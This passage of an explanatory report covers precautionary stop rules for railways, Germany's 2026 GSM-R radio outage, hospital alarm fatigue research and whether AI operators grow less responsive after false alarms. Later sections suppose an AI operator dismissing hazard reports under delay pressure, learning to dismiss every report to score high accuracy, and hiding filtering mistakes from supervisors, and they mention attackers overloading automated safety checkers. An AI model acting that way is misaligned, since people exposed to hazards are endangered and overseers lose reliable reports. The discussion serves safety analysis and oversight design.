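- The report gives specific information about a malfunction at an identified crossing.
- It comes from a railroad employee, a police officer, a highway traffic official or another public employee acting in an official capacity.

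If a police officer reports that the gates at a named crossing stayed up as a train approached, the railroad must warn the crew of any approaching train before it reaches the crossing, notify the police force responsible for the area and arrange another way to warn road users. Train speed then depends on who is protecting the road. Trains may pass at normal speed if a uniformed officer is at the crossing, or if there is a properly equipped flagger for each direction of traffic. If there is a flagger but not one for each direction, the limit is 15 mph until the locomotive is through. If nobody is there, the train must stop so a crew member can get off and hold back the traffic.

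A motorist's report that the same gates had failed would not meet the definition, however accurate it was. Railroads must run an emergency phone line for such calls and post the number at crossings. When a member of the public reports a malfunction, the railroad must try to warn approaching crews and must investigate, but the call alone does not trigger the duty to stop and flag. If the railroad sends an employee who finds the gates broken, that employee's report counts as credible and the stricter duties begin. If a car is stuck on the track, the railroad must try to warn trains no matter who calls.

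The two conditions are rough substitutes for a likelihood ratio. Officials have less reason than most callers to invent a broken gate, and some have training that makes honest mistakes rarer. A report that names the crossing and the fault is also easier to disprove, which should deter some pranksters. But the first person to notice a broken gate is often a driver who has just nearly been hit. The definition may give that driver's account too little weight, and the lighter duty to warn crews only partly makes up for this.

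British signallers need a qualified person to lift a halt after a bridge strike, whereas American railroads need an official source before the strictest crossing rules apply. This is partly because a damaged bridge may bring down the next train, while most trains would pass a crossing with broken gates without hitting anyone. The American approach is harder to abuse as long as the railroad can tell a real police officer from an impostor. An AI operator that trusted callers because they sounded official would lose that protection, since an impostor can sound official too.

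### The case for not letting the operator decide

A precautionary stop rule requires signallers to disregard some relevant information. They must stop the trains even when they have good reason to think that a caller is drunk or has named the wrong bridge.

One reason is that discretion has to be very accurate to save money. If 1,000 calls correctly report strikes on the weak bridge and 20 of those strikes cause dangerous damage, halting every time wastes £98 million on 980 needless halts and avoids losses of £1 billion, at the costs in the invented example. An operator that decides case by case and correctly identifies half of the harmless strikes saves £49 million. But if it also wrongly dismisses just one of the 20 dangerous strikes, it loses £50 million, which is more than it saved. The argument weakens quickly as hazards become rarer or false reports multiply, because halting every time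 then wastes more money relative to the losses it avoids.

Supporters of fixed rules also argue that a stopped train is usually safe, so an unnecessary stop does limited harm. They say fixed rules protect staff from pressure to keep the service running, and are quick to apply and easy to audit.

A rule that requires signallers to stop trains after a bridge strike plausibly shields them from pressure to keep trains running, because they don't have to justify the halt to an angry manager. Halts have an obvious cost, since Network Rail compensates train companies for many delays, while an avoided accident doesn't appear in the accounts. But the pressure can shift to whoever writes the special instructions that let trains run, and to the examiner at the roadside, who knows how many passengers are waiting.

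An AI operator has no career to protect, but its training and instructions may both favour keeping delays down. That could push it towards dismissing reports as effectively as a manager's phone call could push a human operator. A fixed rule would help only if separate software enforced it, stopping the trains whatever the model concludes.

Simple rules help people decide quickly. After an incident involving an irradiated fuel flask, a British signaller needs the answers to five yes-or-no questions, including whether the wagon has derailed and whether there is a fire nearby. If any answer is "yes", trains must be stopped on all lines at the location. Even a tired signaller can apply this rule correctly. The speed of a simple rule matters less for an AI operator, which could calculate a threshold for stopping trains within a few seconds.

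Auditing matters more for an AI operator than for a signaller, because it is hard to reconstruct why a model accepted or rejected a particular report. With a fixed rule, an owner can check whether the operator complied just by comparing the times of the report and the halt. The rule also produces better records, because inspecting after every report shows the owner what share of reports were true. If the operator dismisses reports without checking, the owner discovers a mistaken dismissal only when something collapses.

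However, a railway could follow its rule perfectly and still stop trains far too often, so compliance does not show that the rule is good. The British rules are also public, so a malicious caller can read which reports stop trains and which only slow them.

### How safe is a stopped train?

Stopping a train removes the energy that does most of the damage in a collision or derailment. The safety of the people on board then depends on where the train is and how long it stays there. In March 2018, icy conditions left several trains stuck near Lewisham in south-east London, and some passengers climbed down beside electrified rails. Staff had to switch off the power, which kept other trains stuck for longer.

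Under the British rules, people on the line are a hazard, so the signaller has to stop and caution every train that would pass them. One long halt can therefore cause several more if passengers leave the stopped train. A rule that treats every stationary train as safe does not account for this, and an AI operator would miss it too if it ended its assessment once the train stopped.

The rules already take into account where trains stop. After a dangerous goods incident, signallers must avoid stopping other trains in the immediate area, unless the wagon or container is undamaged. Holding trains at the previous station is much better than stopping them between stations, but it takes longer, and there might not be time if a bridge may already have fallen.

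### Germany's railway radio fails

Late on 23 June 2026, trains stopped across Germany because the railway had lost GSM-R, the digital radio that links drivers with control centres. Nobody had reported a danger on the track. The most detailed official account is *Bundesweite Einstellung des Schienenverkehrs durch eine GSM-R-Störung*, in which the transport ministry of Baden-Württemberg answers questions from a state legislator, Nüssle (2026).

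Workers replaced a network switch during scheduled maintenance, and a software fault followed that produced no error message. The backup system was fully functional, but without that message it did not start automatically. The loss of radio triggered a mandatory procedure. Philipp Nagl, the head of the company that runs the tracks, said the procedure calls for holding passenger trains at stations and parking freight trains (Rahn, Majumdar and Dockery, 2026, *German rail service resumes after nationwide breakdown*).

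The radio fault made broken rails and fallen trees more dangerous, though no more common, because controllers could no longer rely on the radio to warn a moving train. In the threshold calculation, losing the radio raised the danger from every hazard that a timely warning would normally have contained. This doesn't establish that the increase was enough to justify stopping a whole country's trains, and the federal railway regulator had not finished its inquiry when the ministry replied in August.

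The procedure brought the trains to a safe state. They stopped in a controlled way, passengers waited at platforms, and the ministry knew of no effects on safety in its federal state. But in the south-western region, which covers Baden-Württemberg and parts of its neighbours, the halt delayed 613 trains by a total of more than 450 hours. Freight trains were fewer than a quarter of those but accounted for half of the delay, since some stayed parked long after passenger services had resumed. The ministry could not establish how many passengers were affected. Some travellers' journeys lasted through the night, and not every town had hotel rooms for them, according to ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled work* (2026).

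A second precaution lengthened the halt. Staff had to rule out a cyberattack before they could switch to the backup by hand, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ausfall des Funksystems* explains. The ministry said they made the switch after about 90 minutes. There was a case for waiting, because an attacker who had disabled the first system might have been ready to attack the second, but the check delayed thousands of people while a working radio system stood idle. An owner writing a stop rule also needs to account for the restart procedure, which determines how long the halt lasts.

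The stoppage spread so far because so much depended on one system, GSM-R. *Ist die Bahnfunkinfrastruktur in Deutschland stabil?* (2026), by the German engineering association VDE, describes GSM-R as a centralised network in which a fault at the core can bring down a very large area. Faults in public mobile networks nearly always stay local. Some lines in Baden-Württemberg have their own operating radio, and the ministry told Nüssle that traffic on those lines largely continued.

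A railway run by an AI would also depend on cameras and sensors that an attacker could cut off. If the AI had to halt trains whenever it could not check conditions on the line, the attacker could stop them this way without forging a report. If it kept them running, it would do so without being able to see hazards. The owner could reduce both risks by dividing the network into sections with separate sensors and communications, and by deciding in advance which losses call for slower running and which for a halt.

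### Where there is nothing safe to stop in

Much of the case for a precautionary stop rule depends on the system being safe once it stops, so it is weaker where stopping is dangerous. An airliner whose crew receive a bomb threat has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Hospital staff who hear that their piped oxygen may be contaminated have to connect patients on ventilators to cylinders before closing the valve, because those patients would suffer within minutes without oxygen.

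When a grid operator switches off a heavily loaded line, its electricity moves to other lines. If those are already near their limits, they may overload and disconnect too, so a precaution against one fire could black out a region. A fake report sent on a hot afternoon, when demand is high, could do far more harm than the same report at night.

Fixed rules are still possible in these places, but an instruction to "stop" is not enough. The rule has to specify a condition the system can reach, such as a landing at a particular airport or a supply from cylinders, and the operator has to know how long that condition will last. A hospital with two hours of bottled oxygen, for example, has that long to find out whether the report was true.

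## What do repeated false alarms do to the people who must respond?

A rule that stops trains on every report causes many needless halts. Even if an AI operator makes the decision, people have to inspect the site, and they learn that most reports are false. Psychologists call the resulting alarm fatigue the *cry-wolf effect*, after the fable of the boy whose neighbours stopped believing him.

Hospitals are a good place to measure the effect of repeated false alarms, because a bedside monitor can sound hundreds of times a day. It gives an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a limit. Researchers call an alarm *actionable* if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. A *nonactionable* alarm may be false, for instance because a child has kicked off a sensor. It may also be accurate but need no response, just as a sensor on a railway bridge might correctly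 register a lorry strike that the bridge can easily withstand.

### Filming nurses in Philadelphia

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Half of the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. Up to six cameras per room recorded the monitor, the patient and every door or window a nurse could look through. The monitors gave 5,070 alarms in 210 hours. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and only 1.0% on the ward.

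The team then timed how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable ones the same patient's monitor had given in the previous two hours. All times in the table are in minutes.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: modelled response | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
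|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

Between the lowest and highest groups, the modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In the raw ward figures, nurses answered half of the alarms in the top group within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the bottom group, but left a quarter of them for nearly an hour or longer. So nurses were slower to answer some alarms, not all of them. The top groups are small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and their modelled times do not differ significantly from those of the middle groups.

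Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for how ill each child was or how busy each nurse was. They first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms, and they filmed only during the day on weekdays. Four of the nurses said the cameras made them respond faster. Slow responses could also have caused some of the nonactionable alarms, rather than resulting from them, because when a nurse is busy elsewhere, a loose sensor keeps triggering alarms until someone fixes it.

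The team's next study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017, was large enough to account for many of these factors. The researchers analysed 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses. The monitors gave 11,745 alarms, of which 50 (0.4%) were actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but only 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, though other circumstances did.

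| Circumstance | Median response (minutes) | Comparison group | Median response (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient is on the complex care service | 5.3 | Patient is not | 11.1 |
| An earlier alarm needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm did | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

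Nurses also became a little slower with each hour of the shift, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

The later result considerably weakens the earlier one. Workload or the patients' condition may have produced the 2015 pattern, or two hours may be the wrong period to look at. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the researchers suggested chronic fatigue might matter more than short-term exposure. New nurses' quicker responses fit that idea, but new nurses may also hurry because they can't yet tell which alarms can wait.

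Nurses reached the 50 actionable alarms in under a minute on average. HealthDay reports that slow responses endangered none of the 100 patients, and quotes Bonafide as saying the nurses were doing "a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". But with only 50 actionable alarms, the true rate of harmful delays could be as high as about 6%, even if none of those alarms led to one.

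### Evidence from other hospitals

Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, looked for studies of monitor alarms from 1980 to April 2015. In the 24 observational studies they found, the share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36%. Many of these studies had a high risk of bias. Often a single person decided which alarms were actionable, and nobody tested whether a second person would agree.

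Only two of the 24 studies compared nurses' response times with their exposure to alarms: the 2015 Philadelphia study and one by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues. The latter found that nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. It found no link between response time and the number of *false* alarms, which does not fit the cry-wolf explanation well. Patients with many alarms of any kind make more work for nurses, and that alone could account for the 12-second difference.

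A newer study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), recorded 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the high-severity time, while an extra 4.8 added one second to the low-severity time. The two busier departments averaged 120 alarms an hour. If the effect is proportional, that load adds about one second to the response to a high-severity alarm and 25 seconds to the response to a low-severity one. Confirming an alarm involves less than examining the patient, so these times can't be compared directly with those from Philadelphia.

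Other recent work covers the burden of alarms more than response times. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites a figure of about 820 device alarms a day for each adult in intensive care, or one every 105 seconds. According to *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), earlier studies found that between 72% and 99% of alarms were nonactionable, and recent reviews still put the share as high as 94%. More than half of nurses silence or disable alarms, according to the review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025). *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and sleep problems related to alarms.

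### Deaths after missed alarms

In the summer of 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care in an American hospital with a head injury from a falling branch. His heart rate rose, his blood oxygen fell, and his monitor sounded alarms for both. Staff did not come until an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage, and died after doctors withdrew life support several days later.

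The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes this case in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). Its database of serious incidents includes 98 involving alarms that were reported between January 2009 and June 2012. In those incidents, 80 patients died and 13 permanently lost some bodily function. A separate US Food and Drug Administration database holds reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010.

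It is hard to tell how many of these deaths repeated false alarms caused. The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives counts only for other factors, and one incident could involve several. Someone had wrongly turned off the alarm signals in 36 incidents, and alarm fatigue is a plausible reason. But the alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30 incidents, and staff could not hear it everywhere in 25, so those patients needed more warning. Most reporting is voluntary, and the Commission warns against using its data to draw conclusions about how often such events happen. Even so, its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require hospitals to improve the safety of their alarm systems.

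### What people do with unreliable alarms in the laboratory

Experimenters can change the share of alarms that are true while holding everything else constant, which no hospital can do. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book on false alarms appeared in the early 1980s, threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off and then threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less, a cry-wolf effect on fear. Later researchers studied the effect on behavior. According to a summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

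In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called *probability matching*. Manzey and colleagues write that only about 10% answered all the alarms when most were true or none when most were false. If a person can't tell one alarm from another, the best response under the threshold calculation is always to answer all of them or none.

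Matching can cost far more than it saves. At the invented bridge, a needless halt costs £100,000 and a timely one avoids a loss of £50 million. Suppose the staff receive 100 alarms, of which 25 are true. If they answer 25 at random instead of all 100, they avoid about 56 needless halts and save £5.6 million. But they also carry on through about 19 real hazards, which costs more than £900 million. The students had much less at stake, and people might match less if a mistake could kill someone.

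An unreliable aid can be worse than none. Wickens and Dixon reviewed the evidence in 2007 and put the threshold at about 75% reliability, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007). Below that level, people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore. Reliability here means the share of the aid's judgements that are correct, including its silences, so the threshold is of little use for rare hazards. If a bridge is damaged on one night in 10,000, a sensor that never sounds is correct on 99.99% of nights.

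The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is trusting the alarm when it is silent and so not checking for oneself. In his account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. For example, a controller who has sent engineers to ten bridges that turned out to be undamaged may hesitate over the eleventh report, and one whose sensors have never missed anything may stop looking at the cameras.

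An owner who changes an alarm's threshold therefore affects both. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while an imperfect alert warned them of possible collisions. The alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in one experiment, and missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms in another. The pilots complied less readily with the second alert, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that extra false alarms can be worth accepting to avoid misses. However, 72% of the alarms in their second experiment were true, while 1% of those on the Philadelphia ward were actionable. Manzey and colleagues also cite several experiments in which false alarms affected reliance as well as compliance, so the two effects are not always separate.

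Their own four experiments, with 256 participants in all, tested what happens when people can check an alarm. Participants did a simulated quality-control job alongside other work, with an alarm that was true between 10% and 90% of the time. When they couldn't check and no more than half of the alarms were true, most participants ignored a significant number of them. In the second experiment they could look at the raw data, although this took time from another task, and the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. It stayed small when checking took more effort. But adding another simultaneous task changed how participants responded, so the benefit of being able to check depends partly on having time to do it.

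### Worn down or sensibly sceptical?

A nurse may leave an alarm unanswered because she has heard so many that she no longer notices them, or because she noticed it and judged from the evidence that it could wait. Alarms from most hospital monitors are very weak evidence of an emergency because emergencies are rare, just as most warnings of a damaged bridge are false because few bridges are damaged. Someone who treated every alarm as an emergency would neglect other patients.

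Much of the hospital evidence favours the second explanation. Nurses in Philadelphia responded quickly to lethal rhythms and to children who had already needed help, and more slowly when a parent was there to call them. Each difference makes sense if nurses were estimating how likely the patient was to be in danger. Bonafide and colleagues proposed, in a passage that Healio quotes, that nurses use rules of thumb "to make intuitive judgments about the probability" of a life-threatening condition. If the nurses' attention had simply worn out, they should have been slow to answer the actionable alarms too. In Sweden, a heavier load of alarms mainly delayed responses to minor ones. If Manzey's participants in Berlin had stopped noticing alarms altogether, being able to check an alarm would have made much less difference to them.

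Other findings fit desensitisation better. Nurses answered alarms more slowly as a shift went on, though nothing suggests that the alarms became less likely to be real. Tiredness would explain that even without false alarms. Nobody came to the man with the head injury for an hour, even though he had two readings worsening together, which is much stronger evidence than a single brief alarm. Probability matching fits neither explanation well. The students had clearly noticed how often the alarms were true, so they were not desensitised, but they used that knowledge badly.

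Sometimes staff get more alarms than they can answer. In the median session that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, one patient's monitor gave 75 alarms in about five hours, or one every four minutes. A nurse with four such patients would get about one a minute. She could not visit a room for each alarm, even if she was alert and trusted the monitor. An observational study that does not measure workload will tend to count the alarms she leaves unanswered as alarm fatigue.

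On balance, sceptical judgement and lack of time explain more of the measured delay than desensitisation does. That conclusion applies to alarms over hours. Almost none of this research followed the same people for the months or years that a railway controller would be exposed to false reports.

The remedy depends on the explanation. A worn-out team needs fewer alarms and more rest, while a sceptical team needs better evidence with each alarm. Halving the number of alarms would do little for the sceptical team if those that remained were just as likely to be false. In the 2015 study, a nurse's phone showed only the room number and the word "monitor", which gave her no reason to hurry to one room rather than another. Scepticism is also dangerous because a real alarm can look exactly like the false ones before it. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the staff with false reports.

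With either explanation, a needless halt costs more than the delay and the inspection. Suppose a needless halt at the invented bridge makes staff one percentage point less likely to act on the next true report, and there is a 1 in 10 chance of a true report before their confidence recovers. The average loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × £50 million, or £50,000. This raises the cost of a needless halt from £100,000 to £150,000, and the likelihood ratio a report needs from 20 to 30. Both probabilities are invented. Hospital studies can't supply the first because they mostly give response times rather than the chance that someone responds at all.

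### What happened when hospitals cut the alarms

Hospitals have shown that they can remove a large share of alarms. Paine and colleagues reviewed eight studies of attempts to do so. The table gives the results of seven. In the eighth, which tested sending alarms to nurses' pagers after a delay, alarms declined gradually.

| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the blood-oxygen limit from 90% to 85% (recovery room, randomised trial) | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6%, against 2% |
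| Disposable instead of reusable heart-monitor wires (randomised trial) | 29% fewer lost-signal alarms; about as many from interference | No adverse outcomes |
| New electrodes every day | 46% fewer per bed | Not reported |
| Wider limits and reclassified alarms (one hospital unit) | 43% fewer | Not reported |
| Wider limits and reclassified alarms (cardiac unit) | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
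| Several changes together (children's ward) | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deterioration |
| Oxygen monitoring for every patient, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient per day; no earlier count | Rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |

In the randomised trial of the oxygen limit, staff had fewer interruptions, but more patients went short of oxygen for over a minute, so success shouldn't be judged by the number of alarms. The hospital in the last row of the table had the best patient outcomes, and its transfers to intensive care also roughly halved. But it had started to monitor every patient on the ward, so the improvement may have come from the extra monitoring rather than from fewer alarms. Paine and colleagues list no response times for these eight studies, so the listed results can't show whether staff came sooner once there were fewer alarms.

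Waiting a few seconds before sounding alarms can also eliminate many of them. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), a study of a newborn unit in Kenya, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have held back every true alarm by the same amount. Researchers who reanalyzed data from the oxygen-limit trial calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit did, but could have delayed the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

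A few studies looked at how staff responded. The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center reports that nurses responded 15% to 59% faster after researchers reduced the number of alarms sent to the nurses' phones. The 2026 review of intensive care nurses cites work by Bi and colleagues in which training in alarm management reduced both false alarms and alarm fatigue. Neither result isolates the effect of having fewer alarms, since a new phone system or a training course can change how people work in other ways.

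*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that after intensive care nurses received training, the false share of alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9%. The share that nurses answered effectively, by checking the cause and then dealing with it or telling a doctor, rose only from 38.9% to 46.9%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the units may have contributed. Alarms had become more than twice as likely to be true, but nurses still responded ineffectively to more than half of them. Staff may need to see many true alarms before they change their habits, and people who look after bridges would very rarely see one.

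## Do repeated false alarms make an AI operator less responsive too?

Software does not get tired. Apart from some randomness in its output, an AI operator will treat the thousandth hazard report as it treated the first unless its training, its inputs or the resources available to it have changed, and false alarms can change all three.

Sometimes the operator should become less responsive. Suppose a sensor on the invented bridge detects 99% of serious damage, and its maker says it gives a false alarm on 0.5% of nights without such damage. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of about 200, ten times what a halt requires. If the sensor then gives false alarms on 10 of its first 100 nights, the ratio is probably nearer 10, and the operator should stop halting on that sensor's alarm alone. A human controller who did the same might appear to have alarm fatigue. The change is a fault only if the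 operator discounts the sensor more than its record justifies, keeps discounting it after a technician has repaired it, or starts to doubt other sensors too.

| How false alarms could weaken the response | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The operator remembers a source's record and discounts it | Experiments with games and exam questions, not hazard reports |
| Retraining on old alarms teaches it to dismiss new ones | Conjecture |
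| Its own earlier verdicts, still in view, influence the next one | Experiments on other kinds of judgement; a small effect in an uncertain direction |
| Reports exceed its computing capacity | Experiments on automated safety checkers |
| Reports exceed the capacity to inspect | Arithmetic rather than experiment |
| The person supervising it responds less | Studies of people and alarms; conjecture for people who supervise AI operators |

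### Learning to discount a source

Language models are good at working out who is reliable. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could pick out the most reliable of four peers from their past interactions. On one set of exam questions, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a harder set, leading models stayed above 85%, while small ones managed 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. An AI operator with a log of who reported what could probably do the same.

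The danger is that it will then judge a report by its sender alone. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested models on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the wolves hidden among them. When a model trusted the accuser, true and false accusations changed its suspicions by similar amounts. When the accuser was a wolf that the model distrusted, larger models resisted the accusation more than smaller ones did, even if it was true. This is close to a cry-wolf effect, because a model is less likely to believe a true warning from a source it has stopped trusting. But Werewolf players have a motive to lie, so they are more like suspected saboteurs than faulty sensors.

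Distrust can also make an AI operator check more. If it doubts a caller, it can send someone to look, if possible. When it has no way to check, it can act on its doubt only by giving the report less weight, so discounting is most dangerous for reports that nobody can verify.

No model in these experiments received a long run of false hazard reports followed by a true one. An owner could run that test by adapting the design of *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), in which a partner fails on a fixed schedule. The study compares how often a model pays to check the partner's work with how often a copy that remembers no earlier games does so. The owner would send the same true report to two copies of an AI operator, only one of which has the log of past false alarms. If the copy with the log halts less often over many trials, the log is the cause. The owner would then have to decide whether the log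 justified the difference.

Retraining could also make an AI operator discount hazard reports. This would be harder to reverse than discounting caused by a log of false alarms, because the owner can delete the log but would struggle to find and remove a habit learned in training. Suppose a company trains the next version of its operator on old reports, of which 1% were true, and rewards it for classifying them correctly. A model that dismisses every report would score 99%. The company can avoid this by penalising misses in proportion to the loss they cause, but it may not notice the problem if it looks only at overall accuracy. This risk follows from how training works, but it remains conjecture for AI operators.

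### A context full of false alarms

A language model's *context* is the text it processes to produce an answer. If an AI operator handles a whole night's reports in one conversation, its earlier verdicts are still in the context when the next report arrives.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a history of mostly identical answers affects how models judge computer code, online comments and meals. Twelve models judged the same items alone and after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large on items the model was unsure about, and 5 earlier answers had as much effect as 50. Histories of mostly "no" had about one and a half times the effect of histories of mostly "yes".

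Temkit concludes that models drift towards their earlier answers, but the published figures leave some doubt about the direction. A positive score is supposed to mean a drift towards the earlier answers, yet the average score is negative. In addition, about 7% of the answers could not be classified, and the effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

Even a small drift towards dismissing reports would be expensive. At the invented bridge, halting five percentage points less often would save an average of £5,000 per false report but lose an average of £2.5 million per true one. If a run of dismissals instead made the operator slightly too ready to halt, the cost would be much lower.

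Temkit's simplest remedy is to start a fresh context for every item. For an AI operator, this would also delete useful information, such as the fact that the same caller has reported six intact bridges as collapsed. The owner could track each source's accuracy outside the conversation and give it to the operator as a number, so that the operator can use it without rereading its own refusals.

Very long inputs cause a separate problem, more like tiredness at the end of a shift. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) tested AI agents on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Of the 29 models, 28 did worse at identifying sleep stages in recordings of at least 20 hours than in those under 8 hours, with a median fall of 44%. The length of the recordings caused this, not false alarms, but an operator that keeps every false report in its context makes its own input longer.

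### More reports than anyone can check

An AI operator can read reports much faster than engineers can inspect bridges. Suppose a railway has six inspection crews, and each inspection takes an hour and a half, about as long as the halt at Lancaster. If 40 reports arrive together, the crews will start on the last bridges after nine hours. An operator that lets trains cross some of those bridges in the meantime will look less responsive, even if it judges each report as it did before.

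Computing capacity is limited too, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that attackers can overload the automated safety checkers that review an AI agent's actions.

The effect of overloading an AI operator depends on what the system does by default while it waits for a decision. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemical-plant system in which agents propose a response to a fault and software checks it against the plant's limits. If the agents produce no acceptable plan in time, control passes to a separate safety system, so overloading them would tend to cause more shutdowns. Overloading an operator that carries on until it reaches a decision would instead lead to too few shutdowns.

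Many proposed arrangements also include a human supervisor, who does tire. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 industry survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67% of the alerts and said that 83% were false. An AI operator that needs approval for every halt would pass its false alarms to someone in a position similar to theirs. If that person stops reading the requests carefully, the whole system becomes less responsive even though the software has not changed. The human alarm studies make this plausible, but they did not involve people supervising AI operators.

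An AI system could protect the supervisor by filtering the reports first, but the supervisor wouldn't see the filter's mistakes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) warns that a security alert may get no further review once an AI agent has closed it. The 2023 survey's figures suggest that human teams leave many alerts unexamined anyway, so the filter should be compared with what people would actually have read. One safeguard is to have staff inspect a random sample of the dismissed reports. Another is to have models show analysts the evidence rather than a recommendation, as advised by a long-running study in a live security centre that *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* also cites.

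### An agent that resets industrial computers

Le and Stadler (2026), researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built an agent that decides when to interrupt equipment. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, they made a software replica of a small industrial network, with three supervisory computers and two controllers that each run a water tank, and attacked it repeatedly.

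Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts of the traffic between parts of the network and to or from each computer and controller. It can reset one supervisory computer, one tank's process or everything, or take no action. A reset reboots the machine and changes its credentials and network address, which shuts out an intruder but may briefly interrupt the process.

The agent never sees the intruder directly, so it keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network. One guess might be that the intruder has broken into a single computer but not yet touched the tanks. After each period, the agent updates every guess using a model of what could have happened, then favours the guesses that fit the new packet counts. This method is called a *particle filter*. If 150 of the 500 guesses include a corrupted tank, the agent puts the probability at 30%. A neural network, trained by trial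 and error in simulation, turns these probabilities into an action.

Le and Stadler compared the agent with a threshold rule much like the one for the invented bridge. The rule multiplies the probability of each stage of intrusion by its cost, adds the results, and resets a machine when the sum exceeds the cost of the reset. A corrupted tank costs 10 units per period and resetting its process costs 3, so the rule resets the process when the probability of corruption exceeds 30%.

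In simulation, the trained agent's total costs were consistently lower than the threshold rule's. One likely reason is that the rule counts only a single period's cost. Even when an intruder has certainly broken into a supervisory computer, the rule doesn't reset it, because the break-in costs 1.5 units per period and a reset costs 2. But the intruder can use the following periods to reach the tanks. An AI operator would make the same mistake if its estimate of L left out the harm that builds up while it waits.

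The agent also performed nearly as well as one that could see the whole state of the network. However, Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent's guesses rely on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender might not have. Le and Stadler also simplified the traffic model, because they had 40,000 periods of data (14 days) and a full model would have needed about 100 million. They leave limits on unsafe resets to future work.

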